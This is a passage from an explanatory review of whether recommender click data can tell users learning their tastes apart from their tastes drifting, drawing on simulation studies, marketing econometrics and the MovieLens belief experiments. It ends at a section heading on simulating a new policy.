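Most evaluations test whether simulated users behave like real ones. Zhang and colleagues had 500 people and 500 simulated users browse the same recommendations, and the click rates were 30.0% for the people and 29.6% for the simulated users. Agreement was weaker on which items they chose. Across six recommenders, the correlation between simulated and real item popularity was 0.52 to 0.55 for magazine subscriptions but 0.12 to 0.19 for films.

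Zhang and colleagues also report that the three internal states follow their reference values closely. But those reference values come from running real users' clicks through the same equations, so the comparison can't show whether the equations describe anyone's mind. They acknowledge this, and note that clicks alone don't determine a unique sequence of psychological states.

In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) train smaller language models on feedback from eight domains, including films, books and news. A larger model writes possible reasoning for each real choice, and the researchers select training data to favour reasoning that leads to that choice. This improves prediction. But selecting for the right choice doesn't favour the true explanation, because "she has grown to like documentaries" and "she has found out that she likes documentaries" can lead to the same choice.

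*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) places simulated users in a daily routine and checks whether they recover people's past preferences and predict those people's ratings. It lists lasting changes in preference as a future addition, especially important if researchers use the simulator to train recommenders that influence people over time.

| Simulator | What changes in the user | Comparison with real people |
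|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Preferences and expected slates | None |
| Saracay and colleagues | The set of known features | Whether people could state a preference after getting help |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reserve, satisfaction and self-congruence | Clicks and item popularity |
| Yang and colleagues | One written profile | No quantitative calibration |
| Wei and colleagues | No separate taste or belief | Choices |
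| *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* | No lasting preference change yet | Past preferences and ratings |

None of these comparisons tests belief change and taste change separately. The sweater study comes closest to testing belief change, because it observed people before and after they received information, but it didn't measure enjoyment. Ratings could provide evidence about taste, but predicting a rating doesn't show that the person's taste has changed since an earlier rating.

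Matching the amount of change in real behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measures what it calls preference drift by comparing the categories a person engages with on consecutive days. On a scale from 0 (the same categories) to 1 (no overlap), the average change was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for users in a synthetic dataset. The synthetic users were clearly too repetitive. But people's tastes don't change by nearly two thirds overnight, so most of the daily variation in real users must come from something else, such as mood, errands or what the platform showed them. A developer could raise the synthetic figure to 0.63 by giving users unstable tastes, making them try unfamiliar categories or varying their slates, and the score wouldn't distinguish between these changes.

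## Why click records rarely separate learning from drift

A learning model and a drift model often predict nearly the same clicks, and sometimes exactly the same ones. Even an operator with a complete record of a viewer's clicks may therefore be unable to choose between the models by checking which predicts better.

### A gap of two percentage points

The first documentary viewer has a taste of 0.8 but starts out expecting 0. If her signals average 0.8, her expectation after n films is 0.8 × n/(n + 1).

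The learner can be compared with a viewer who always knows her own taste, which starts at 0 and moves half of the remaining distance to 0.8 with each documentary. This drift rule is simpler than the one contrived earlier to match the learner. Both viewers click with a probability equal to the logistic function of what they expect, which is no longer multiplied by 4.

| Documentaries watched | Learner's expectation | Learner's click probability | Drifting viewer's taste | Drifting viewer's click probability |
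|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 59.9% | 0.40 | 59.9% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 63.0% | 0.60 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 64.6% | 0.70 | 66.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 67.9% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 67.3% | 0.80 | 69.0% |

An analyst would need about 3,500 choices to tell 64.6% from 66.8% with a standard statistical test (5% significance, 80% power). All of them would have to come from viewers with the same taste who had watched exactly three documentaries, and each viewer makes only one or a few choices at that point. The gap is largest after the fourth film, at 2.4 percentage points, and then slowly shrinks.

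The analyst also has to estimate the learner's taste from the same clicks, which makes the learning model more flexible. If the learner's taste is 0.88 instead of 0.8, the learner's click probabilities stay within about one percentage point of the drifting viewer's for all nine films.

### An exact match

With enough data, an analyst could detect even a gap of one point. Identification is a harder problem. It concerns whether an analyst could tell two explanations apart even with unlimited data of the same kind. A small change to the learner's beliefs is enough to make identification fail.

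Suppose her taste is still fixed at 0.8, but she thinks it may wander between one documentary and the next, by a random amount with a variance of 0.5. Her uncertainty then goes through the same cycle with every film:

1. Before the film her variance is 1, the same as the variance of the signal, so she gives the film a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = ½.
2. Watching it reduces her variance to ½.
3. Before the next film she adds ½ for the change that may have happened in between, which brings her variance back to 1.

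She therefore gives every film a weight of one half, however many she has seen:

new expectation = old expectation + ½ × (enjoyment − old expectation)

If the learner enjoys each film at 0.8, her expectation rises to 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and then 0.75, exactly as the drifting viewer's taste does. The drift rule is the same formula, except that taste replaces expectation and the film's pull replaces enjoyment. If the pull varies from film to film in the same way as the learner's enjoyment, every possible sequence of clicks has the same probability under both models, so click records from more viewers would not help tell them apart.

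Adding a dislike of uncertainty to the choice rule would not help separate learning from drift either. The learner's variance is 1 before every film, so the penalty would always be the same and would look like a slightly lower general willingness to click.

The match also holds for step sizes other than one half. A learner's step size stays at K if her variance before the first film is K/(1 − K) times the signal's variance and the variance of the change she allows for between films is K²/(1 − K) times the signal's variance. For a K of 0.1, the step size in the mere-exposure example, these multiples are about 0.11 and 0.011. Her step size can also change over time if she varies how much change she allows for. The only limit is that it can't shrink faster than it would if she were certain her taste was fixed, so a step size of K must be followed by one of at least K/(1 + K).

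The two viewers differ while they watch, but a record of clicks doesn't show how. The learner's enjoyment of her first documentary is about 0.8, whereas the drifting viewer is indifferent to documentaries when she starts her first one.

### Signs that could tell them apart

Learning and drift do have different typical effects on behaviour. But each difference distinguishes them only under an assumption that clicks alone can't verify.

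One such difference is that a learner who regards her taste as stable reacts less and less to new films. The first film moves her expectation halfway towards what she felt, and the tenth moves it one eleventh of the way. Under a drift rule with a fixed step, the tenth film carries as much weight as the first. Because both viewers' clicks level off as they approach 0.8, an analyst has to compare reactions to equally surprising films. Even then, shrinking reactions could come from drift if tastes settle with experience, as they do in some of the drift models described earlier, and steady reactions could come from learning if the user thinks her taste might change.

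Learning and drift differ more clearly when a film disappoints. After three films the learner expects 0.60. If her enjoyment of the fourth is only 0.10, her expectation falls by a fifth of the difference, to 0.50. Under the mere-exposure rule, the same film would still pull her taste towards documentaries. Using this difference to tell them apart requires evidence that the film disappointed her, such as a low rating or an early exit. It also assumes that exposure alone causes drift, but under the operant-conditioning rule of Curmei and colleagues, a disappointing film lowers taste as well.

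Information that a viewer gets without watching anything should affect only her beliefs. If a trusted friend with similar tastes tells her she would love documentaries, she will expect more from them if she is still learning her taste, but has no reason to if she already knows it. This assumes that information doesn't change taste, which is doubtful for advertising. Economists distinguish informative advertising from persuasive advertising, which directly changes how much people want a product. *Learning Models*, a survey of marketing research by Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), describes one way to tell them apart. Information matters less as buyers gain experience, so an advertisement that still affects very experienced buyers is probably persuading them. In a 2003 study of yogurt purchases, Daniel Ackerberg found a strong informative effect and no significant persuasive one.

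Learning should also have almost no effect on choices between things a person knows well. Someone who tires of an album after a hundred listens probably isn't still learning what it sounds like. Sguerra and colleagues found a fall in listening to classic rock albums, which is easier to explain as a change in enjoyment than as learning. But this reasoning assumes that the listener remembers her past experience and that the item has stayed the same. Ching and colleagues describe models in which consumers forget, so even a long-standing customer can learn again from a recent purchase.

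The last sign is that well-calibrated beliefs don't move in a predictable direction. If a viewer could foresee that she would expect more from documentaries next month, she should expect more from them now. Her current expectation must therefore equal the average of the expectations she might hold later, which is called the martingale property. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses this property to show that the squared changes in a belief should, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty. For someone with the first documentary viewer's initial beliefs, the squared change should average 0.5 for the first film, as her variance falls from 1 to 0.5, and the squared changes over nine films should add up to 0.9 on average.

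Her expectation climbs steadily because her taste happens to be 0.8. Across many viewers who start by expecting 0, tastes should average 0 if their beliefs are well calibrated, and the rises and falls in expectation should cancel. If new users' expectations of documentaries rise on average, either their tastes are drifting or they underrated documentaries on average at the start. The analyst also has to include viewers who stopped watching. Viewers who are pleasantly surprised keep watching, so expectations will be higher among those who remain even if the average over everyone hasn't changed.

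Real beliefs often violate the calibration assumption. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the predictions moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also prove that a person's series of expectations can't be used to judge whether they are rational without some measure of how uncertain they were, because any series, however erratic, can be likely for a rational person who thinks extreme outcomes are possible.

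Clicks don't show how sure viewers are, but viewers can report this. The two viewers whose clicks match exactly would give different answers. Before every film, the learner would report a variance of 1, and the drifting viewer, who knows her taste, would report a variance of 0.

### Learning about detergent

Marketing researchers had the same problem with supermarket scanner data, which record what each household bought but not how much it liked the product. Households tend to buy the brand they bought last time. In 1996, Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane proposed a model in which households do this partly because they are still learning about the brands.

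A household in this model has an uncertain belief about each brand's quality and updates it using the same weighted average as the first documentary viewer. A detergent may remove one stain and fail on the next, so each use is a noisy signal. Television advertisements are also signals, but in the fitted model they are much noisier than use. Households may dislike uncertainty, which favours the brands they know, but they also plan ahead and may try an unfamiliar brand to learn how good it is.

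Ching and colleagues describe a test of this model on purchases of liquid detergent by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The estimates used 51 weeks of data from a panel that ran from 1986 to 1988, in which television meters recorded which advertisements each household could have seen. Three of the seven brands were introduced during the panel, so familiarity with the brands varied.

The learning model's main rival was a "loyalty" variable, an average of past purchases that gives recent ones more weight. After each purchase, it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the brand the household bought. Comparing the two models is therefore much like comparing the drifting viewer with the learner. The loyalty model depends on when past purchases happened, while the learning model depends only on how many there were and how well they went.

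The learning model fitted better than the loyalty model. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the loyalty model scored 7,531, a learning model with short-sighted households 7,384, and one with households that plan ahead 7,378. This was surprising because the loyalty model was built to fit purchase histories flexibly and the learning model is much more restrictive.

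The result is good evidence against a habit that gives most weight to the latest purchases. It is weaker evidence for learning, because a taste that settled with experience could produce the same pattern. The estimates also rest on the assumption that households' initial expectations were right on average. Erdem and Keane could not determine those expectations, so they set them equal to the average true quality of all the brands.

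The estimated effect of advertising depended heavily on the model and was not significant in the loyalty model. In a simulation with the learning model, Erdem and Keane raised a household's weekly chance of seeing an advertisement for the brand Surf from 23% to 70%. Surf's market share barely changed for about four months, but the effect was substantial after seven or eight. The loyalty model could easily miss such a slow effect because it gives less weight to older advertisements.

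Behavior that looks like learning can also have explanations that involve neither taste nor beliefs about quality. Ching and colleagues report that, for ketchup, a learning model and a stockpiling model fitted essentially the same data about equally well. Both predict that frequent discounts make people less willing to pay full price, either because people take a low price as a sign of low quality (learning) or because they can save money by waiting for the next discount (stockpiling).

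### Differences that were there from the start

Past choices can predict later ones even if nobody learns anything or changes their tastes. Suppose half of a service's users click on 90% of the documentaries they see and the other half on 10%, and these rates never change. Someone who clicked on the last documentary has an 82% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 18% for someone who skipped it. An analyst who didn't know there were two types of user might conclude that one click greatly increases the chance of another.

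Economists call a real effect of past choices on present ones structural state dependence. Learning from consumption and taste drift caused by consumption are both forms of it. When lasting differences between people merely create the appearance of such an effect, it is called spurious state dependence. According to Ching and colleagues, the econometrician Gary Chamberlain showed in 1984 that for data on choices between distinct options, a sufficiently flexible pattern of hidden differences can always explain the record without any structural state dependence. Separating structural from spurious state dependence therefore requires an assumption about how people differ. Without one, choices alone can't show that past consumption affects later choices, let alone whether it does so through learning or taste.

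Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, measured how much such assumptions contribute. They looked for brand loyalty, defined as an effect of the last purchase on the next. The lowest estimate consistent with choice data alone is always zero. After they added assumptions common in models of demand, loyalty accounted for anywhere from 10.8% to 72.2% of choices across the product categories they studied.

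Differences between people can also be mistaken for learning. The basic detergent model assumes that a brand has the same true quality for everyone, and that households come to prefer different brands because they had better or worse luck with them. A household that has always preferred one brand will then appear to have learned to prefer it. Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, tested this by joining a survey of consumers' brand preferences to the same people's purchase records. The stated preferences predicted choices quite well, and without them the model "vastly overstated" learning about packaged goods. *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, which also joins survey answers to scanner data, reports that a standard model without the survey answers similarly overestimates brand loyalty.

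These findings don't rule out learning about products. Most shoppers have bought detergent or toothpaste for years, so they have little left to learn. A new user of a film service has much more to learn about documentaries if she has never seen one. But if she watched fifty on television before she signed up, the service's record begins after most of her learning has happened.

Scanner data have the same gap, which econometricians call the initial conditions problem. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) studies the bias it causes in estimates of state dependence. Erdem and Keane had three years of data and used the first two only to estimate what each household already knew. A recommender's operator could do something similar for users with long histories but not for new ones.

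### Testing what the last purchase does

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, came closest to testing learning against drift with purchase data. They first showed that consumers' tendency to repeat purchases remained after flexible allowances for lasting differences in preference. Temporary swings in taste that carried over from one purchase to the next did not explain it either. They then compared three explanations:

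- loyalty, in which buying or using a product changes the consumer's preferences;
- search, in which finding out about the alternatives takes effort;
- learning about quality.

Loyalty in this sense is a form of taste drift. Dubé and colleagues tested for learning using the first of the signs above. If consumers are learning, the latest purchase should matter less to those who have already bought the brand many times. In data on margarine and frozen orange juice, its effect was about the same however often consumers had bought the brand, which the researchers took as evidence against learning.

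Ching and colleagues dispute this conclusion for two reasons. First, in the test's equation, each further purchase adds the same amount to a brand's appeal, but for a learner the fiftieth tub of margarine should add almost nothing. Second, a learner's latest purchase may have disappointed her. When beliefs are well calibrated, good and bad surprises roughly cancel, so averaging over buyers might show little effect of the latest purchase at any level of experience.

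The second objection especially matters for recommenders because their logs usually record that someone watched a film, but not whether it was better than she expected. The test is evidence against a simple version of learning, in which each purchase reassures the buyer, but a little less than the one before. It doesn't rule out learning in general. Margarine and orange juice are also familiar products, so even a perfect test might find little learning about them.

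### Purchases disrupted by hurricanes

Another approach is to look for events that force people to choose something different. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler (2022) used U.S. hurricanes. People stock up on bottled water before a storm, shops run out of some brands, and regular customers have to buy others. If past choices affect later ones, some of those customers should keep buying the new brand for a while.

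A simulation by Levine and Seiler shows why they needed such an event. Simulated consumers choose among three products. In one version, each consumer strongly prefers one product, and past choices have no effect. In the other, the preference is weaker, but whatever the consumer bought last gets a bonus. Consumers repeat about 65% of their purchases in both versions, so a researcher who sees only normal purchases can't tell the versions apart. After some products have been temporarily unavailable, consumers with strong preferences go back to their old behaviour on the next trip, while those with the bonus take several weeks.

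The real data covered 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. The main analysis followed 2,201 households that bought water around the time of a storm and had bought it at least four times in the preceding months. In the two weeks around a hurricane, the share of brands that were new to the household rose from 20% to 30%. Levine and Seiler compared each household's last purchase before this period with its first one after. Households were as likely to choose the same brand in these two purchases as in any two purchases before the storm, so the forced switch had no detectable effect.

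When the researchers applied the usual method to the same product, using variation in prices, they did find an effect of past choices. They suspect that the usual method goes wrong because discounts often coincide with advertising or better shelf space, or because it models the differences between consumers too crudely. The main advantage of the hurricane comparison is that it doesn't need to model those differences. Its weak point is that the researchers didn't observe the empty shelves directly, but inferred them from the surge in demand and the brand switching that followed.

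Levine and Seiler tested only the effect of the previous purchase, not learning that builds up over several purchases. Still, if one purchase of an unfamiliar water had taught many households that they liked it, fewer would have immediately gone back to what they bought before. There is little to learn about water, and these households bought it regularly, so the result may not apply to films.

A similar disruption occurs when a streaming service loses the licence for a popular series and viewers turn to something else. If they abandon the replacement as soon as the series returns, watching it probably had little lasting effect on their tastes or beliefs. If they keep watching the replacement, the operator learns that past viewing affects later choices, but not whether it changed viewers' tastes or their beliefs.

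Some events mark the start of learning instead of disrupting a routine. The birth of a first child brings parents into the market for nappies, so researchers know roughly when their experience begins. Ching and colleagues report that learning and deliberate trial were important in this market, while stockpiling mattered much less. They also describe Mark Israel's study of car insurance, where customers find out how good their insurer's service is when they file a claim after an accident. A customer who leaves soon afterwards was probably disappointed. Drift is an unlikely explanation, because an accident gives people information about their insurer without much changing what they want from one.

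## Asking users what they expect before they choose

An operator can ask people what they expect of a film before they watch it and how sure they are, whereas it can't control hurricanes or insurance claims. How sure they are would distinguish the two documentary viewers on the first day. Preference surveys have helped marketing researchers interpret purchase records, and a film site can go further by asking about individual films both before and after recommending them.

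### The MovieLens experiment

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment of this kind on MovieLens, a free, noncommercial site where people rate films and get recommendations. Users can't watch the films on the site. Its home page begins with a row of eight "top picks", each with the rating the system predicts the user would give it.

The researchers start from a model in which users' tastes are fixed but their beliefs change. In this model, a recommendation can increase viewing in two ways. It can bring to mind a film the user wouldn't otherwise have considered, which the researchers call exposure, and it can give her information about how much she would like it.

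To separate the two, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings for each user and went down the list in threes. From each three, they assigned one film at random to each of these groups:

- Recommended films could appear in both the top picks and a survey.
- Exposure-only films could appear in the survey but never in the top picks.
- Control films appeared in neither.

Each user therefore had 250 films in each group, with nearly the same predicted ratings. Users might still come across any of these films elsewhere, but random assignment made this equally likely for all three groups.

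Users saw the survey before the home page, at most once a day. It covered ten films and showed only each film's title and poster. For each film they hadn't seen, users gave the rating they expected to give it and their certainty on a five-point scale. The questions made users think about a film without telling them the system's prediction, so the survey also served as the exposure. Four films from each survey returned in the next one, two from the recommended group and two from the exposure-only group. This let the researchers compare expectations before and after a recommendation.

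They invited 4,572 active users, who had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films. Of these, 1,452 enrolled, and the main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. The study ran from the end of March to the end of October 2021, with most users invited in mid-April.

### How much more people watched

In Aridor and colleagues' preferred estimate, users watched 1.2% of control films. Exposure alone added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added another 1.8, for a total of 3.2%. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the difference from control films, but the regression table shows them as added to the effect of exposure.) The size of each effect depends on which films the researchers include and what they count as watching.

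| Films included | Measure of watching | Control | Exposure-only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | Stricter | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Threes with at least one film that the user was shown | Stricter | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| The same threes | Looser | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Only high-ranking films from the survey | Stricter | – | 1.5% | 2.7% |

MovieLens can't observe what people watch at home. The stricter measure requires evidence that the user watched the film during the study. The looser measure counts every new rating, including ratings of films the user saw years ago and remembered only because the survey asked about them. This may be why exposure seems to matter so much more on the looser measure.

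The last row gives the fairest comparison of recommendation with exposure. In the second and third rows, some exposure-only films never appeared in a survey, so those rows understate the effect of exposure. In the last row, users had answered questions about every film, and recommendation still raised viewing from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Aridor and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to information, but some of it may come from further exposure. A recommended film appeared in the survey and then again on the home page, perhaps on several days. A user who already meant to watch it might only have needed a second reminder.

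Recommendation also led people to look films up. Users visited the details page, which has the trailer, cast and synopsis, for 1.2% of the films that appeared only in the survey and for 5.7% of those that the site also recommended. Exposure alone had no effect on these visits. The increase is partly due to convenience, because the home page linked to the details pages and the survey didn't.

### How expectations changed

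People's survey answers helped predict what they watched. Among exposure-only films, viewing was about one percentage point higher for each additional star of expected rating. It was about three points lower for the least certain answers than for the most certain, which matches the penalty for uncertainty in the fixed-taste models.

The answers were also reasonably accurate. On average, users' expected ratings matched the ratings they gave after watching, and the two differed more when users had been unsure. Users were more certain about popular films and sequels.

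On average, recommendation had no significant effect on users' certainty or on the gap between their expected rating and the system's prediction. Only users who were unsure to begin with moved in the direction the researchers had predicted, and they moved very little. For a user at the lowest level of certainty, the fitted equations imply that the gap narrowed by just over 0.05 stars and that uncertainty fell by about a fifteenth of a step on the five-point scale.

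Changes this small can't explain much of the extra viewing. Recommendation raised viewing by 1.2 percentage points, but the associations between answers and viewing suggest that these changes would raise it by only about 0.1 points, even if both favoured the film. However, the second survey covered only films that the user still hadn't watched. If a recommendation changed her mind completely and she watched the film that evening, the survey missed her new expectation. An increase of 1.2 points is about one extra viewing per 80 films, so these missing cases could account for the whole effect.

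Recommendations also increased viewing more for films that people already felt sure about than for films they were unsure about. For a film with an expected rating of 3.5 stars, the fitted equation gives an increase of about 3 points at the highest level of certainty and about half a point at the lowest. This result is harder to reconcile with the informational explanation, because recommendations that work by informing people should matter most for films they are unsure about. Reminders would explain the pattern at least as well as information does.

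In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the same study, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) again conclude that information matters more than exposure. They add that recommendations influence viewing through beliefs, especially among less experienced consumers. This supports the informational explanation, since people who have seen less have more to learn. It also suggests that an experiment on people with at least 100 ratings may understate how much newcomers learn from recommendations.

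### What people learn about similar films

The experiment also tested whether information about one film affects beliefs about others. MovieLens rates how well each of 1,128 tags fits a film. By this measure, the three films most similar to *Lady Bird* are *Booksmart*, *Eighth Grade* and *Wildlife*. Users tended to have similar expectations of similar films, and to be about equally sure of those expectations.

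Users were also more certain about a film if they had watched similar ones. Whether they had been recommended similar films made no detectable difference. The estimate for recommendations is imprecise, but its margin of error rules out an effect as large as the one for watching.

These are associations, because the researchers didn't control what people watched. Someone who loves westerns may watch a lot of them and also read about them, and some of her certainty may come from the reading. Still, the result for watching is what the fixed-taste models predict. The users' answers show that most people are unlike the second documentary viewer, who always knew her own taste and so had no uncertainty to reduce.

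The third documentary viewer, whose taste drifts while she learns about it, would also report growing surer with each film, so such reports don't show that tastes stay fixed.

### The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset

After the experiment, the researchers collected beliefs in a way that demanded less of users. For the MovieLens Beliefs Dataset, Aridor and colleagues replaced the separate survey with a row on the home page, just below the top picks. From March 2023 to May 2024, this row showed each user eight films that she hadn't rated:

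- three drawn at random from a set of films that the researchers renewed every month
- four from that set that were also among the 100 films with the highest predicted ratings for her
- one recent release.

About half of each monthly set was the most popular films in each genre, and a quarter was the highest rated. Most of the rest were popular new releases or films quickly gaining ratings, and about 5% were chosen at random. The set initially contained about 10,000 films. In July 2023, once the researchers had a better idea of how often people responded, they cut it to about 1,100 to get more answers per film.

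If a user marked a film as unseen, the site asked what rating she expected to give it and how certain she was, as the survey had. If she had seen it, the site asked for her rating and roughly when she had watched it. GroupLens (2024), the research group that runs MovieLens, also released the requests users ignored, the system's predicted rating for each film and a log of the recommendations each respondent saw. With the respondents' 1.7 million ordinary ratings, a researcher can compare the ratings people expected to give with those they later gave.

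Unlike a click record, the dataset can therefore show whether a user who skips documentaries is sure that she dislikes them.

The main problem is the low response rate. The site made about 3 million requests and received 28,457 answers, fewer than one per 100 requests. About one user in seven ever responded, and those who did gave beliefs about fewer than nine films on average. The response rate hardly depended on a film's popularity or on how much its ratings varied, so the selection of films may not be a serious concern. The selection of users is more of a concern, because those who volunteer their expectations may think about films more carefully than those who don't, and their beliefs may be more accurate.

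The data also include few beliefs about recommended films. For the average respondent, only 9.5% of the films with a recorded belief appeared among her recommendations, or roughly one film per person. Measuring how a recommendation changes a belief requires an answer from before it and another from after it, and there can't be many such pairs. The researchers also left the site's normal recommendations in place, so the recommended films were ones the system already predicted the user would like. Comparing them with other films therefore doesn't isolate the effect of recommending them. Aridor and colleagues acknowledge that their data are most limited on how recommendations change beliefs.

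### Answers that follow the displayed rating

Even a complete set of answers would not be a pure record of what people think. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review experiments in which they changed the predicted rating people saw. On a five-star scale, raising the displayed prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because the answer stays close to a number the person has just seen.

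The effect appeared with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It appeared even when people had watched a programme minutes earlier, so poor memory wasn't the only cause. After listening to a sample of a song, people offered to pay almost 20% more for it if the displayed rating was one star higher. Average ratings from other users had about as strong an effect as personalised predictions, but showing both didn't double the effect.

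Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying the prediction. Graphics biased people less than equivalent numbers, but none of the seven designs removed the bias. A list of recommendations without any ratings, however, caused no discernible bias. The bias therefore seems to come mostly from the number itself.

How to interpret such a shift depends on when the user is asked. Before she watches a film, a good recommender's prediction is evidence about whether she will like it, and moving toward it is a sensible way to learn. After she has watched it, the prediction should hardly matter, because she knows how she felt. If her rating still follows the displayed number, she may be reporting something other than what she felt, or she may trust the system to know the "correct" answer. The number may also have made her actually enjoy the film more. Her answer can therefore mix belief,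 taste and the effect of the question page.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses ratings to track taste. Suppose a viewer would give documentaries 3.5 stars if she saw no prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4.5. She then gives the next one about 3.85. If each rating becomes the next prediction, her following two ratings are about 3.62 and 3.54. The error shrinks, so anchoring alone doesn't push her ratings to an extreme. But if the site kept displaying 4.5, her ratings would stay too high, and an analyst could easily conclude that her taste had moved in the direction the recommender favoured.

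Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) conceded in *The Value of Recommender Systems*, their plan for the MovieLens experiment, that expected ratings might move toward the system's prediction because of anchoring. They argued that if users also became less uncertain, this would support the explanation that the prediction had given them information. That would be some evidence, but seeing a predicted rating might also make people feel surer without telling them anything useful.

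The survey guarded against anchoring better by leaving out the prediction. Users had seen it next to the top picks, but usually on an earlier visit. Expected ratings hardly moved on average, so strong anchoring probably didn't last between visits. Nobody has measured how quickly anchoring fades. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, most studies have looked only at immediate effects.

### Adding a measure of taste

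Neither the experiment nor the dataset tests whether anyone's taste changed. A film drops out of the MovieLens survey once a user has watched it, so the researchers normally get one rating per film from each user and can't see whether that user would rate it differently later.

The random assignment doesn't help with this either, because it compares different films for the same user. If recommended documentaries made a user fonder of documentaries in general, she would also become more likely to watch the documentaries in her control group, so the comparison wouldn't show the change.

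A test of taste drift would have to assign users at random as well. For six months, half of them could get top picks with many more documentaries than usual, while the other half got the normal mix. Everyone would complete two extra tasks before and after this period.

In the first task, users would rate films they already know well, including some documentaries, without seeing their old ratings or any prediction. If the treated group's ratings of familiar documentaries rise relative to the comparison group's, learning about those films is an unlikely explanation. The comparison group matters because people forget films and use rating scales differently over time. Showing a scene first would be better still, so that users don't rely entirely on memory.

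This task wouldn't work for someone like the first documentary viewer, who doesn't know any documentaries well. The second task would give every user a few short films at random, some of them documentaries, and ask how much she enjoyed each one right after watching it. People normally rate only what they chose to watch, and they choose what they expect to like. Random assignment removes this selection. The films would come without predicted ratings, averages, reviews or a "recommended for you" label, so that none of these could anchor her rating. The second round would use new films drawn at random from the same pool.

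The combined answers would distinguish between explanations that look the same in a click record. The table shows what should happen to users who started out like each documentary viewer, and to a user whose taste and beliefs don't change but whose answers follow the displayed ratings.

| Measure | First viewer (learning) | Second viewer (drift) | Anchored user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on documentaries | Rise | Rise | May rise |
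| Expected rating, with a high prediction on display | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Certainty | Rises | Already high | Unclear |
| Rating of a familiar documentary, no cues | Same | Rises | Same |
| Enjoyment of a random documentary, no cues | Same | Rises | Same |

Such a study needn't be huge. Suppose one person's enjoyment of different documentaries has a standard deviation of one star, and everyone watches ten short documentaries in each round. If tastes within each group change by similar amounts, about 80 users per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 stars with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With one documentary per round, the study would need almost 800 users per group. Real groups would need to be larger, because people's tastes would change by different amounts and some users would drop out.

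Changes in users' expectations and standards could still affect the results. A user who has learned that she likes documentaries may enjoy the next one more because she expects to, even if her taste hasn't changed. The researchers could check for this by truthfully telling some users in the comparison group that people like them tend to enjoy documentaries. If that alone raised their enjoyment, expectations could also explain part of any rise in the treated group. Standards can change too. After fifty excellent documentaries, an old favourite may seem ordinary, and the user may rate it lower even though she likes documentaries more than ever. Asking her to choose between a familiar documentary and a familiar comedy would avoid some of the problems with rating scales, but not all.

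Asking users what they expect might affect the ratings they give later. If a user says she expects to give a film four stars, she may feel bound to give it about that many. The researchers could therefore ask only a random half of the users for their expectations. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018) did something similar in a 40-person study of recommended songs. In one condition, people answered questionnaires before and after listening, and in the other only afterwards.

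Finally, both groups should repeat the tasks a month or two after the top picks return to normal. Six months of documentaries might leave people temporarily tired of them, which would hide a lasting increase in their taste for documentaries, or might create a short-lived enthusiasm.

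## Measuring how far a recommender moves preferences

A randomised study of taste takes months and exposes people to the policy whose effects are in doubt. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating those effects beforehand. They train a model on past slates and choices, use it to infer users' current preferences, simulate how those preferences would change under a new policy, and compare the result with a baseline trajectory, the path the preferences would have taken otherwise.

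Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned about recommenders that plan for long-run engagement, because such a system can increase engagement by making users easier to satisfy. It may have more content for some preferences than for others, or people with strong preferences may click more. In a talk about the paper, they use the example of news readers whose preferences lie between dry journalism and sensationalised news.

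They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a user's choices at the moment, which is closer to revealed interest than to taste. They acknowledge that this leaves out long-term preferences.

### Inferring preferences from choices

A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. An assumed choice rule then turns this distribution into a prediction about the next slate:

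P(choice) = sum over possible preferences of P(choice | preferences, slate) × P(preferences | history)

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The network never receives anyone's actual preferences.

Suppose a user likes either documentaries or comedies, and half of the slate is documentaries. Under the choice rule in the paper's simulation, with a typical amount of randomness, a documentary lover picks a documentary 73% of the time and a comedy lover picks one 27% of the time. If the network assigns a 60% probability to her being a documentary lover, the predicted chance that she picks a documentary is 55%. If she picks one, the probability that she is a documentary lover should rise to 80%, before accounting for any change in her preferences since then.

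The earlier simulators needed a hand-written drift rule. Here the network learns from data how preferences change, and the researcher supplies only the choice rule. Carroll and colleagues think learning both at once is too difficult with existing methods.

Even with the right choice rule, different distributions over preferences can predict the same choices. If a user is equally likely to be a documentary lover or a comedy lover, the predicted chance that she picks a documentary from a half-and-half slate is 50%, the same as if she were certain to be indifferent. A slate with 80% documentaries would help distinguish the two cases, because the predictions would be 76% for the first and 80% for the second. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but found that it caused no problems in their experiments, where they limited the network to distributions made up of four bell-shaped curves.

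### Simulating a new policy

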